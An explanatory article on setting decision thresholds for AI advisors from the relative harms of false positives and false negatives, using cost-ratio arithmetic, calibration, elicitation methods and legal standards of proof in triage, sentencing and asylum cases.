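# Encoding asymmetric and irreversible harms in AI decision support

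## Two kinds of error and the threshold between them

An AI advisor is a predictive model or language model whose output informs a person's or an agency's decision. Researchers have built such models to forecast violence among people on probation and to sort patients by urgency. According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a campaign briefing of October 2026, the UK Home Office uses two language-model tools in every asylum decision, one to summarise interviews and the other to search country policy.

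Most of these decisions are between acting and holding back, and either choice can be wrong. Often one error does far more harm than the other, and sometimes the harm can't be undone. Training an advisor to be right as often as possible ignores that difference. Encoding an asymmetric harm means stating how much worse one error is and using that number to adjust the threshold where the advice changes from holding back to acting.

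### The errors in three decisions

In a removal case, the action is to return a person to the country they fled, which would be justified if they would be safe there. *Artificial intelligence for a reduction of false denials in refugee claims* (Evans Cameron, Goldfarb and Morris, 2020) calls the refusal of a claim that should have succeeded the "wrong mistake". In emergency triage, the action is to refer a patient for urgent care. In sentencing and supervision, the action is harder to specify because the same forecast of reoffending can support actions ranging from a prison term to more frequent meetings with a probation officer.

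A false positive means acting when the condition that would justify the action is absent, and a false negative means not acting when that condition is present.

| Action | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a person from the country | A refugee faces persecution. The claimant bears it, often for good. | Someone who would have been safe stays. The host state bears the cost and can reopen the case. |
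| Refer a patient for emergency care | A healthy patient loses some hours and the department loses a bed. Both recover. | A patient with an emergency goes home. The patient bears it, sometimes for good. |
| Imprison a defendant | A harmless person loses months or years. Release and compensation repair part of it. | A dangerous person goes free. A victim may suffer permanent injury or death. |
| Supervise an offender closely | The offender puts up with extra checks and the agency wastes staff time. The agency can stop at any point. | An offender whom closer supervision might have stopped harms someone. The victim bears it. |

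The term "false negative" therefore gives little indication of who is harmed. A false negative is the worst outcome for a patient in triage, but it means freedom for a defendant facing prison. In asylum work, the label also depends on what the model is trained to detect. A wrongful removal is a false positive if the model is trained to recommend removal, but a false negative if it is trained to recognise refugees. The two kinds of error are also called Type I and Type II errors in statistics, and false alarms and misses in signal detection. It is safer to name an error by what happened, such as a wrongful removal, a missed emergency or a needless referral.

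Which error is worse can also depend on how the same forecast is used. In Philadelphia, Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009), in *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*, asked probation officials how they weighed the two errors of a model that predicts homicide charges. The officials thought missing a future killer was about ten times worse than flagging someone harmless, since a wrong flag meant little more than intensive services that might do the person good anyway. If a sentencing judge used that forecast, a wrong flag would mean a prison term. Babii, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Binary choice with asymmetric loss in a data-rich environment*, consider the judge's problem and conclude instead that the greater the harm of jailing someone wrongly, the fewer people the court should detain. The officials' ten-to-one ratio applies only to the action they had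 in mind, not to every use of the model.

### From a probability to a decision

An advisor's probability estimate, p, is the chance it assigns to the condition that would justify the action. This estimate alone doesn't determine whether to act. In an example from Evans Cameron and colleagues, the forecast gives a 70 percent chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella still depends on how unpleasant it is to carry one compared with getting wet.

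Call the cost of a false positive c_FP and the cost of a false negative c_FN. The cost ratio is the cost of the graver error divided by the cost of the lesser one. Suppose for the moment that correct decisions cost nothing. Acting is then a mistake only if the condition is absent, which has probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p)·c_FP. Holding back is a mistake only if the condition is present, so its expected cost is p·c_FN. The two are equal when

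(1 − p)·c_FP = p·c_FN

Collecting the terms in p gives c_FP = p·(c_FP + c_FN), and therefore

p = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

This value of p is the threshold. Above it, acting has the lower expected harm, and below it, holding back does. If a missed emergency is ten times as harmful as a needless referral, the threshold is 1/(1 + 10) = 1/11, or about 9 percent. The hospital should therefore refer a patient with a 15 percent risk, even though that patient is very probably fine. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, regards the essence of the subject as the fact that it can be right to act as if one thing were true when the other is more probable, as when a bank blocks a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

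The same ten-to-one ratio can put the threshold at the other end of the scale. If a wrongful removal is ten times as bad as wrongly letting someone stay, c_FP is the larger number and the threshold is 10/11. An official should then remove a person only when at least 91 percent sure that the person would be safe.

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, use the same rule to decide whether to support a student who may drop out, where unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000. They elicit a model's probability before giving it any costs, because the stakes should affect the action but not the probability. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so 10 and 100 would give the same answer. The costs need not be in money, and Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness as alternatives.

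Correct decisions also have costs. A patient with a true emergency who is referred promptly still needs a bed and may still have a bad outcome. Babii and colleagues account for this by treating each cost as a difference, so c_FN is the harm of missing the emergency minus the harm that remains when staff catch it. All the figures must then use the same baseline, which is easy to get wrong. Elkan found this mistake in the cost table published with a German credit dataset. The table assigned a cost of 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid and 0 to refusing one who would have defaulted, although the bank's cash flow after a refusal is the same in both cases.

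A decision system usually has a threshold even when nobody sets one. Elkan notes that standard learning algorithms are designed to maximise accuracy, which implicitly sets the threshold at one half. Reporting a plain error rate also treats both kinds of error as equally harmful, and *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) shows that the rate measures total expected harm only if they are. For example, according to Open Rights Group, 9 percent of the summaries in the Home Office's pilot of its summarising tool were inaccurate or incomplete. That figure gives an omission that makes a claim look stronger than it is the same weight as one that causes a claim to fail.

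According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the department has told its critics that trained caseworkers make the decisions and the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy. This fairly describes who controls the threshold. But caseworkers judge the risk partly from the summary, so a lopsided error in the summary can still change the outcome.

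### Cost ratio and error ratio

The error ratio is the number of errors of one kind that a system makes divided by the number of the other kind. It generally does not match the cost ratio, though people often expect it to.

Take 1,000 patients whose risks an advisor has estimated correctly. Counting a needless referral as one unit of cost and a missed emergency as ten, each group costs the following:

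| Risk of an emergency | Patients | Emergencies | Cost of referring the group | Cost of sending it home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 600 | 12 | 588 | 120 |
| 15 percent | 300 | 45 | 255 | 450 |
| 60 percent | 100 | 60 | 40 | 600 |

At a threshold of 1/11, the hospital refers the 400 patients in the two riskier groups. It makes 295 needless referrals and misses 12 emergencies, a ratio of about 25 to 1, and the total harm is 415. At a threshold of one half, it refers only the 100 patients in the riskiest group. Needless referrals fall to 40, missed emergencies rise to 57, and the total harm rises to 610.

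To get ten needless referrals for every missed emergency, a manager would have to send home about 74 of the 300 patients in the middle group, even though their risk is the same as that of the 226 who are referred. This would produce roughly 232 needless referrals and 23 missed emergencies, and raise the total weighted harm from 415 to 463.

The error ratio depends on the mix of patients as well as on the threshold. If 950 patients had carried a risk of 8 percent and 50 a risk of 60 percent, the same threshold of 1/11 would have produced 20 needless referrals and 76 missed emergencies, making the more serious error also the more common one. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996) makes this argument about criminal trials. Many writers had used Blackstone's ratio of ten guilty people acquitted to one innocent person convicted to derive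 a rule that jurors should be 91 percent certain of guilt before convicting. That rule can lead to any ratio of errors, depending on how many defendants are guilty and how well juries distinguish them from the innocent.

Error counts alone therefore can't show how much worse decision-makers consider one error than the other. *Evaluation of the Emergency Severity Index in US Emergency Departments* (2023) covers 5.3 million visits to 21 Californian emergency departments, where staff sorted patients with the most widely used American triage scale. They rated 28.9 percent of the patients too urgent and 3.3 percent not urgent enough, a ratio of nearly nine to one. Staff could have produced the same figures while treating undertriage as much more or much less than nine times as bad as overtriage, if the patients were hard to tell apart.

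The Philadelphia forecast shows the effect of confusing an error ratio with a cost ratio. The officials had stated a cost ratio of 10 to 1, but Berk and colleagues used it as a target for the ratio of errors. They adjusted the sampling of the training data, with some trial and error, until the forecast wrongly flagged 1,764 people and missed 185 who were later charged with homicide. They judged the resulting ratio of 9.5 to 1 to be very close to the target. Of the 1,901 people flagged, 137 were later charged. That is 7 percent, below the 9 percent threshold that a 10 to 1 cost ratio implies. If a missed charge counts as 10 units and a false flag as 1, the forecast's errors total 3,614 units, which is more than the 3,220 units from flagging nobody and missing all 322 cases.

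The forecast still has some value. The flagged group was about seven times as likely as the average offender to face a charge, and a stricter cut-off might have picked out people well above the threshold. The scheme as built breaks even if a missed case is judged about 13 times as bad as a wrong flag, not far from the officials' rough figure of ten. But the officials could not have told from the near-match between 9.5 and 10 which side of break-even they were on.

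### Calibration

This arithmetic assumes that the stated risks are accurate. When a calibrated advisor gives cases a probability of 20 percent, about 20 percent of them turn out to be true. Suppose the advisor instead reported 7.5 percent for the 300 patients whose real risk is 15 percent. They would all fall below the 1/11 threshold and go home, and the total harm would rise from 415 to 610 even though the threshold had not changed. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) works through a similar example from medical screening, where a missed case is twice as harmful as a false alarm and the threshold is therefore one third. An overconfident model that reports a true risk of 40 percent as 23 percent loses the whole benefit of setting that threshold.

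Calibration also lets an agency revise its cost ratio. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that if the ratio is fixed permanently, a model needs to be calibrated only at the threshold, since elsewhere it only has to put each case on the correct side. If the ratio can change, the probabilities have to be calibrated at every threshold the agency might use.

A model can be well calibrated without being informative. A model that gave each of the 1,000 patients a risk of 11.7 percent would be perfectly calibrated, because 117 of them have an emergency. But it would also put everyone above the threshold and produce 883 needless referrals.

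In asylum cases the difficulty comes earlier. *What “Real Risk” Means For AI-Assisted Refugee Status Determination* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) observes that there is no "ground truth" against which to measure a model. Evans Cameron and colleagues explain that if a state grants a claim, nobody learns what would have happened to the claimant on return, and if it refuses, it is difficult to find out what did happen. Developers can calibrate a model to past rulings, but it then estimates the probability that an official would grant the claim rather than the probability of persecution.

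### Irreversible harm

Irreversible harm is harm that no later decision can undo or adequately compensate. This definition follows Sunstein (2018), who in *Irreparability as Irreversibility* calls a loss irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state of affairs, or if what can be done is not enough. Whether a remedy is enough is a matter of judgment, so irreversibility comes in degrees. A stricter definition would be of little use because it would cover even an hour spent in a waiting room. Time runs one way, so any loss is irreversible in that sense, as Sunstein (2010) remarks in *Irreversibility*.

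The three decisions fall at different points on this scale. A court can free someone it wrongly imprisoned and the state can compensate them, but neither can give back the year they lost. A person wrongly removed can sometimes return after an appeal, if the people they fled have not found them first. A patient sent home with a broken wrist can come back the next day with little harm, while one sent home with a heart attack may die before they can return. How reversible an error is depends on what happens next and how soon someone notices, not just on which kind of error it is.

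The severity of a harm is separate from whether it can be reversed. A hospital can fully refund a ruinous bill for a needless admission, but a needless biopsy can leave a small, permanent scar. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) distinguishes the two properties in environmental law and gives each its own precautionary principle, one for irreversible harms and one for worst cases of enormous size. The harms that matter most in removal and triage are usually both severe and irreversible, which is probably why people confuse the two.

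The threshold formula includes only the size of the harm from each error. A permanent injury may well get a larger number because it lasts longer, but two errors with the same number get the same threshold, even if an appeal could correct one next month and nothing could ever correct the other. The formula also allows only two choices, acting now or holding back, so it has no term for what an agency might gain by postponing an irreversible act until it knows more.

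## Setting the cost ratio: who decides, and on what evidence

How much worse it is to send an emergency patient home than to refer a healthy one is a judgement about harms. No dataset contains the answer, although a hospital's records can show how many patients had an emergency and which of them staff sent home. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, points out that training on the same data with different error costs produces different models, and that the data don't determine which one is right.

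Deciding when to act requires a cost ratio. In an example from Yamin and colleagues, a false negative costs 80 and the cost of a false positive is unknown, so we can't tell whether to act at a probability of 30 percent. If a false positive costs 20, the threshold is 20 percent, and a probability of 30 percent is high enough to act.

An agency that never states a cost ratio still uses one. American parole boards have drawn on forecasts since the 1920s, and *Balancing the costs of forecasting errors in parole decisions* (Berk, 2011) argues that these forecasts have almost always treated releasing a dangerous prisoner and holding a harmless one as equally costly errors. A board could avoid the first error by denying every parole, or the second by granting every one. Any policy in between trades one error against the other, and Berk argues that how a board should make that trade depends on their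 relative costs.

Language models have default cost ratios too. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) inferred them from the models' emergency triage advice. They ranged from a moderate to a strong priority on catching emergencies, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. A clinic that deploys such a model without stating a ratio accepts a value judgement that its clinicians could not easily have predicted.

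### Can the developer leave the judgement to others?

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this risk brings ethics into science itself. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

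Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Suppose a batch of polio vaccine might go to a child or to a pet monkey. The physician needs to be surer than the vet that it contains no live virus, and applying the physician's standard to everything would be wrong for the vet. No single verdict suits both, but they can both use the same reported probability.

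Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that reporting a probability of 15 percent means accepting the hypothesis that it is 15 percent, which also takes a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists don't accept that hypothesis either, but he admitted that the objection was weighty and that such difficulties might be fatal to his view. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) made the objection more practical by pointing out that researchers also risk error when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results, before a probability reaches anyone else. In animal studies of dioxin, a stricter test of statistical significance produces fewer false alarms about cancer but misses more real effects. Officials who see only the finished result can't weigh that choice.

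An AI advisor that reports a 15 percent risk leaves the hospital to set the threshold, as Jeffrey wanted. One that tells a patient to go to the emergency department has already applied a threshold, so its developer can't claim to have left the judgement to others unless the hospital supplied the cost ratio. Reporting a probability isn't enough if nobody using it has a ratio. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, remark that if a model reported a 40 percent risk of cancer and no one knew whether that was high or low, the model would be useless for deciding on a biopsy.

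Douglas's point applies even to an advisor that reports only probabilities, because someone has to define the outcome. In their main analysis, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues counted 64 of 576 triage cases as emergencies. They left out 384 others in which physicians agreed that the patient needed urgent attention but weren't sure it had to be in an emergency department. In a second analysis, they counted those uncertain cases as emergencies and added some textbook cases, for a total of 640 emergencies in 1,248 cases. A developer who trained one model on each definition would get two different probabilities for the same patient, each calibrated to its own definition. Jeffrey's division of labour is still worth building into an advisor, but the agency has to approve the definition of the outcome as well as the cost ratio.

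### Asking the agency

The responsible agency is the natural first candidate to set the ratio, because it has the legal authority and answers for the errors. Philadelphia's probation department chose ten to one. Popp (2017) writes in *Black Box Justice* that this choice probably came from a gut-level ethical instinct. The department moved to 2.5 to 1 after finding that the first ratio flagged far more offenders than it could supervise. This cut the relative weight given to a missed killing by three quarters, although a tight budget doesn't make a killing less serious. The department could have kept its ratio and stated its capacity separately, which would have shown how many people it was leaving without close supervision for lack of money.

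An official body can also publish a threshold, from which patients and doctors can work out the ratio and dispute it if they disagree. The British guideline on suspected cancer, NG12, sets referral criteria meant to identify patients with at least a 3 percent risk. *Clinical Utility of Multicancer Detection in Symptomatic Patients* treats this threshold as an approximation of how the guideline group valued the possible outcomes. At a 3 percent risk, the odds against cancer are 97 to 3, so the group in effect judged a missed cancer to be about 32 times as bad as a needless referral.

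### Asking clinicians when they would act

Most people find it easier to say at what risk they would act than how many times worse one error is than the other. Most of the clinicians in *Navigating the Complexity of Lung Cancer Surveillance Practices* preferred that a lung cancer forecasting tool err towards false positives, but a cost ratio also needs a number, which a risk threshold can supply. If a man would have a biopsy at a 20 percent risk of prostate cancer but not below it, *Extensions to decision curve analysis* infers that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as a needless biopsy, since the odds against cancer at that risk are 80 to 20.

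Doctors often have a third option, which is to order a test. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for this situation. Below the testing threshold the doctor should do nothing, above the test-treatment threshold the doctor should treat without testing, and in between the doctor should test and follow the result. Let Se be the share of true cases that the test catches, Sp the share of healthy patients it clears, and T the harm of the test itself. The expected cost of testing is then

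T + p·(1 − Se)·c_FN + (1 − p)·(1 − Sp)·c_FP

Setting this equal to the cost of doing nothing, p·c_FN, gives the testing threshold:

p = [(1 − Sp)·c_FP + T] / [(1 − Sp)·c_FP + Se·c_FN]

Setting it equal to the cost of treating everyone, (1 − p)·c_FP, gives the test-treatment threshold:

p = [Sp·c_FP − T] / [Sp·c_FP + (1 − Se)·c_FN]

In one example, a missed emergency costs 10, a needless referral costs 1, and a blood test costs 0.1. The test catches 90 percent of emergencies and clears 80 percent of healthy patients. The doctor should test anyone whose risk of an emergency is between about 3 and 39 percent. Without the test, the threshold for referral would be 9 percent. An observer who saw the doctor start testing at 4 percent and mistook that for the referral threshold would infer a cost ratio of 24 to 1 instead of 10 to 1.

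Ebell, Locatelli and Senn (2015), in *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds*, used clinicians' choices to estimate how probable a disease must be before they test for it and before they treat it. They gave 200 American and Swiss clinicians descriptions of patients, randomly varied the stated probability of disease, and asked whether the clinician would rule the disease out, test for it or rule it in. For influenza, the Americans began testing at 4.5 percent and the Swiss at 32 percent. For acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks, the Americans were ready to treat at 76 percent and the Swiss at 58 percent. The researchers suggest that differences between the two health systems may explain these gaps. If so, thresholds inferred from practice reflect local habits and funding as well as how bad doctors think each error is.

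Clinicians who disagree about the ratio may still be able to agree on a model. Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, scores a model at every threshold that someone might reasonably hold. The score is called net benefit:

net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × p_t/(1 − p_t)

Here n is the number of patients and p_t is the threshold. The last factor is an exchange rate that converts needless interventions into cases found. For the 1,000 patients in the previous section, the scores per 100 patients are as follows:

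| A missed emergency counts as | Threshold | Following the model | Referring everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 needless referral | 50 percent | 2.0 | −76.6 |
| 4 needless referrals | 20 percent | 5.0 | −10.4 |
| 10 needless referrals | 9 percent | 7.6 | 2.9 |
| 60 needless referrals | 1.6 percent | 10.2 | 10.2 |

Referring nobody always scores zero. A department whose doctors' ratios run from 1 to 10 should therefore adopt the model, while a doctor whose ratio is 60 to 1 should refer everyone instead. The curve shows whether to use the model, but the doctors still have to choose a ratio before the model can recommend anything for a particular patient. Similarly, *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), on allocating donor kidneys, reports costs at seven ratios from 0.1 to 9, so readers can look up their own.

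### Asking the public

Surveys of the public differ widely on how many false positives are acceptable to save one life. Participants in *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* would accept 205 extra false positives. The paper compares this figure with results from two breast cancer surveys. In one, women accepted about 48 false positives per death avoided. In the other, which asked the question directly, 63 percent of women thought 500 or more was reasonable and 37 percent would tolerate 10,000. The cancers and the wording differed, so an agency that quotes a public preference should also report the question people were asked.

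Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, designed a survey for a decision where the two harms fall on different people. American courts may jail a defendant before trial if the government's interest in safety outweighs the defendant's interest in liberty, but the law doesn't specify how to weigh them. Stevenson and Mayson asked people to imagine being both the detainee and the crime victim. Their questions included how much time in jail would be as bad as being burgled, and whether people would choose a month in jail or a burglary. This compares the harms directly, without converting either into money.

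The median respondent equated one day in jail with a burglary, three days with a robbery and a month with an aggravated assault. Answers were very consistent across race, gender and class, and people who had been in jail or been victims of crime gave similar ones.

These figures imply a very high threshold for detention. A month in jail harms the detainee whether or not the forecast was right, so it is worthwhile only if it is expected to prevent at least one serious assault per person held. Yet in studies of one widely used risk tool, only 2.5 percent of the highest-risk group were rearrested for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail 40 such people for a month to prevent one offence, which on the median answer would do about 40 times as much harm as it prevented.

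Rearrests undercount crime, but even if police caught only one violent offender in four, the risk would be 10 percent and the court would still do ten times more harm than good. The survey also leaves out public fear, the cost of jails and other indirect effects. Stevenson and Mayson expect these to add to both sides of the comparison and not to change the main result. The answers are hypothetical, and a median doesn't show how far people disagree, but the gap is wide enough that the result would hold even with considerable error in the survey.

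### Turning the ratio into a trade

People can easily give a ratio of ten to one without considering what it implies. A good check is to restate the ratio as a trade and ask whether they would accept it. In triage, ten to one means accepting at most ten needless referrals to prevent one missed emergency. An official who would accept thirty has set the ratio too low.

Suppose an official who decides removal cases says that a wrongful removal is ten times as bad as wrongly letting someone stay. Twelve claimants have the same evidence, and one of them, nobody knows which, would face persecution on return. If wrongly letting one person stay counts as 1 unit of harm, removing all twelve causes 10 units and letting them all stay causes 11, so under the stated ratio the official should remove all twelve. Anyone who finds that unacceptable thinks a wrongful removal is more than ten times as bad.

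The question has to be about the next group of patients to refer, not the total. Referring all 1,000 patients in the running example would mean about 7.5 needless referrals for each emergency caught, which a doctor who accepts ten might approve. But among the 600 lowest-risk patients, it would mean 49 for each emergency caught. *Determinants of Physicians’ Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm* asked family doctors how many fruitless urgent referrals they would accept for one cancer diagnosis, and a doctor could take that question to be about either the total or the next group.

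Developers can get the figures needed to set a cost ratio by comparing neighbouring thresholds. In *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram*, a prostate cancer study, raising the threshold from 25 to 30 percent avoided 21 more biopsies but missed 6 more significant cancers. The other 15 biopsies were needless, so the higher threshold avoided 2.5 needless biopsies for each cancer it missed. A patient who thinks a missed cancer is worse than 2.5 needless biopsies should keep the lower threshold.

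The trade-offs people say they would accept can also be impossible to achieve. Harskamp, van Peet and colleagues (2018), in *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, surveyed 313 Dutch family doctors about patients who might have acute coronary syndrome. For patients without typical symptoms, 70 percent would accept missing between 0.1 and 1 percent of cases, and 75 percent wanted at most 50 needless referrals for each case found. Harskamp and colleagues concluded that doctors using clinical judgement alone could miss fewer than 1 percent of cases only by referring virtually everyone, while a limit of 25 to 50 needless referrals per case found would mean missing between 1 and 5 percent. The doctors would have to give up one of these targets or find a better test.

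### Objections to using a number

Some critics hold that the harms have no common measure. Stevenson and Mayson call liberty and security "difficult to compare", and they acknowledge that many thoughtful people think the state should never jail a responsible adult merely to prevent a future crime. That view rules out preventive detention, so it doesn't help a court that detains some defendants and releases others. Wherever such a court sets the threshold, it treats some amount of safety as worth a month of someone's liberty. The objection does count against false precision. An agency that can only place the ratio between five and twenty should test its advisor across that range and examine the cases where the recommendation changes. It could also cap the rate of the graver error without setting a ratio, though someone would still have to choose the cap.

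Another complaint is that those who bear the harm rarely get a say. Harskamp and colleagues did not survey patients and considered their input irrelevant to a study of doctors' attitudes, but concluded that settling an acceptable ratio would need discussion beyond the medical profession. Karaca argues that developers should set error costs according to the values of a model's intended users, which in his credit example means the bank and not the applicant. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) asks developers to state whose values a system represents and how they elicited them. That is a sensible minimum, but disclosure doesn't give a claimant or a defendant any influence over the ratio. Stevenson and Mayson's method does better because each respondent has to consider both positions. A version for removal would have respondents imagine being the refugee as well as a resident of the host country.

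Officials also have reason to fear visible mistakes more than unnoticed ones. Popp describes a Pennsylvania parolee who killed four people in 2010 and told police to "blame the parole board". A prisoner who stays locked up but would have lived peacefully if released never makes the news. Popp notes that such visible failures can push decision-makers towards imprisoning more harmless people. The Dutch doctors also made referrals defensively, partly because they worried about legal consequences. A ratio taken from officials may therefore include the harm a scandal would do to the agency, which is a reason to fix the ratio in advance, publish it and compare it with what the public says.

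The costs also vary from person to person. Vickers and colleagues contrast a patient with young children, who wants to find any lethal cancer early, with an older patient whose doctor doubts that early detection would help. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues argue that costs vary by place too, so different trade-offs may be reasonable in a crowded city hospital and a remote clinic. In medicine the remedy is fairly simple, because an advisor that reports a probability lets each patient and doctor apply their own threshold.

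Courts and immigration officials can't do the same, since every defendant and claimant would choose the ratio that frees them or lets them stay. Letting officials vary the ratio is also risky. Stevenson and Mayson suspect that current detention practice gives less weight to the welfare of defendants, who are disproportionately poor and Black, than to that of potential victims. Their respondents' answers were consistent across groups, which gives no support for valuing one group's liberty less than another's. A public agency is better off publishing one ratio for each kind of decision and a short list of grounds for departing from it, such as a medical condition that makes jail unusually dangerous.

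## Taking a threshold from the law's standards of proof

For many official decisions, courts and legislatures have set a standard of proof, which is how sure someone must be before acting against a person. An agency can treat this standard as a threshold and use it to calculate the ratio of harm between wrongly acting and wrongly failing to act, instead of running a survey. Convictions and removals have such a standard, but emergency triage doesn't, because no court tells a nurse how probable a heart attack must be before a referral.

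The conversion is the threshold formula rearranged. Suppose an official may act against someone only if the probability that the act is justified is above p. The harm of acting wrongly, divided by the harm of wrongly holding back, is then

cost ratio = p / (1 − p)

*Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (Kaplan, 1968) derived the same threshold for criminal trials from the harm of convicting an innocent defendant and the harm of acquitting a guilty one. The English jurist Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as harmful as a wrongful acquittal, it gives the 91 percent rule. But Blackstone was counting people, so he may have meant a ratio of errors, with ten wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction.

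### Standards in American courts

American judges have often explained standards of proof by comparing the harms of the two possible errors. Justice Harlan, concurring in *In re Winship* (1970), wrote that the criminal standard reflects a judgement that convicting an innocent person is far worse than letting a guilty one go. He thought a mistake in an ordinary civil suit is equally serious whichever side it favours.

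In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the US Supreme Court required a middle standard, clear and convincing evidence, for indefinite commitment to a psychiatric hospital. It reasoned that a wrongful commitment can injure the patient much more than a wrongful release can harm the state. But it declined to require proof beyond reasonable doubt, partly because psychiatric diagnosis is seldom that certain, and partly because doctors and relatives keep reviewing the patient's condition and can correct a mistake. The last reason makes the standard depend on how reversible the error is as well as how bad it is.

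*Woodby v. INS* (1966) required "clear, unequivocal, and convincing" evidence of the grounds for deporting someone, because deportation can cut a resident off from the life they have built in the country. Congress later set the standard at "clear and convincing" evidence for people the government had admitted.

None of these judgments contains a percentage. In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), a sentencing case, Judge Jack Weinstein asked the other judges of a New York federal court to put a number on each standard. The table converts their answers into cost ratios.

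| Standard | Act against the person | Judges' thresholds | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Convict a defendant | 76 to 95 percent (Blackstone: 91) | 3 to 19 (Blackstone: 10) |
| Clear, unequivocal and convincing (*Woodby*) | Deport a resident | 65 to 90 percent | 2 to 9 |
| Clear and convincing (*Addington*) | Commit a patient to hospital | 60 to 75 percent | 1.5 to 3 |
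| Balance of probabilities | Order a defendant to pay damages | Just over 50 percent | 1 |

A judge who convicts at a 76 percent probability of guilt treats a wrongful conviction as about three times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and one who requires 95 percent treats it as nineteen times as bad. The legal phrase therefore gives a developer a range, and the agency still has to choose a number within it.

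The standard can also change during a single case while the harm stays the same. A jury must be sure beyond reasonable doubt before it convicts. An American judge can then generally find facts that lengthen the sentence on the balance of probabilities, provided the sentence stays within the range the conviction allows. An extra year in prison is the same loss to the defendant under either standard. It's hard to see why a conviction should make a person's claim to liberty ten times weaker, though one could argue that it weakens the claim somewhat. An agency that borrows a standard should therefore check that the standard comes from a decision like its own.

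### Refugee law and the one-in-ten chance

In asylum cases, the claimant has to prove the danger. If a risk of q is enough to win, an official may refuse only when they are more than 1 − q sure that the claimant would be safe. The implied cost ratio of a wrongful refusal to a wrongful grant is therefore (1 − q)/q.

The 1951 Refugee Convention defines a refugee as someone outside their country because of a "well-founded fear" of persecution over race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a social group. It also forbids states from returning refugees to a place where their life or freedom would be threatened, a rule known as non-refoulement.

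*INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987) is the leading US Supreme Court case on how likely persecution must be for a claimant to qualify for asylum. An immigration judge had refused asylum to a Nicaraguan woman whose brother had been tortured and imprisoned for his politics, because she had not shown a "clear probability" of persecution. The Court held that this was the wrong test, since people can have a well-founded fear of something that has less than a 50 percent chance of happening. It quoted a scholar's example of a country that kills every tenth adult man or sends him to a remote labour camp. Anyone who escaped such a country would plainly have good reason to fear returning. The Court added that a claimant with a 10 percent chance of being shot or tortured could still qualify.

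With q at 10 percent, the ratio is 90/10, so a wrongful refusal is nine times as bad as a wrongful grant. Nine is the minimum, because the Court gave 10 percent as an example of a sufficient risk and did not rule out a smaller one. If 5 percent were also enough, the ratio would be at least 19. The ratio is an inference from the ruling, because the Court relied on the statute's wording and its origins in the United Nations treaty and did not weigh the harms.

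The Upper Tribunal's *DS v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) traces the British test to a 1988 House of Lords ruling that required only "a reasonable degree of likelihood" of persecution. Lord Diplock openly argued that the consequences of a mistake were grave enough to justify requiring less than "more likely than not".

*Cardoza-Fonseca* also describes a second American protection, withholding of deportation (now called withholding of removal), which forbids sending a person to the country where they are in danger. The claimant must show that persecution is more likely than not, which makes the ratio 1, although the feared harm is the same. A claimant with a 30 percent risk is eligible for asylum, but asylum is discretionary. If officials refuse it, the government may return the claimant, because a 30 percent risk is too low for withholding.

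The government argued that it would be anomalous for asylum, which brings more benefits, to have the easier test. The Court replied that officials may still deny asylum to an eligible claimant, whereas they must grant withholding to anyone who meets the stricter test. This reply explains how the two protections fit together, but it doesn't make persecution any less harmful. It is also odd that, under *Woodby*, the government needs clear and convincing evidence that a resident has overstayed a visa, yet it may return that person to a country where the chance of persecution is nearly one half. An agency has to apply the withholding test because it is the law, but where officials have discretion, it should not reuse the test's one-to-one ratio as if it were a considered view of the harm.

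### Real risk and the benefit of the doubt

Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment without exception. Under this ban, a state may not expel someone if there are substantial grounds for believing that they would face a "real risk" of such treatment. The European Court of Human Rights has not set a percentage for "real risk".

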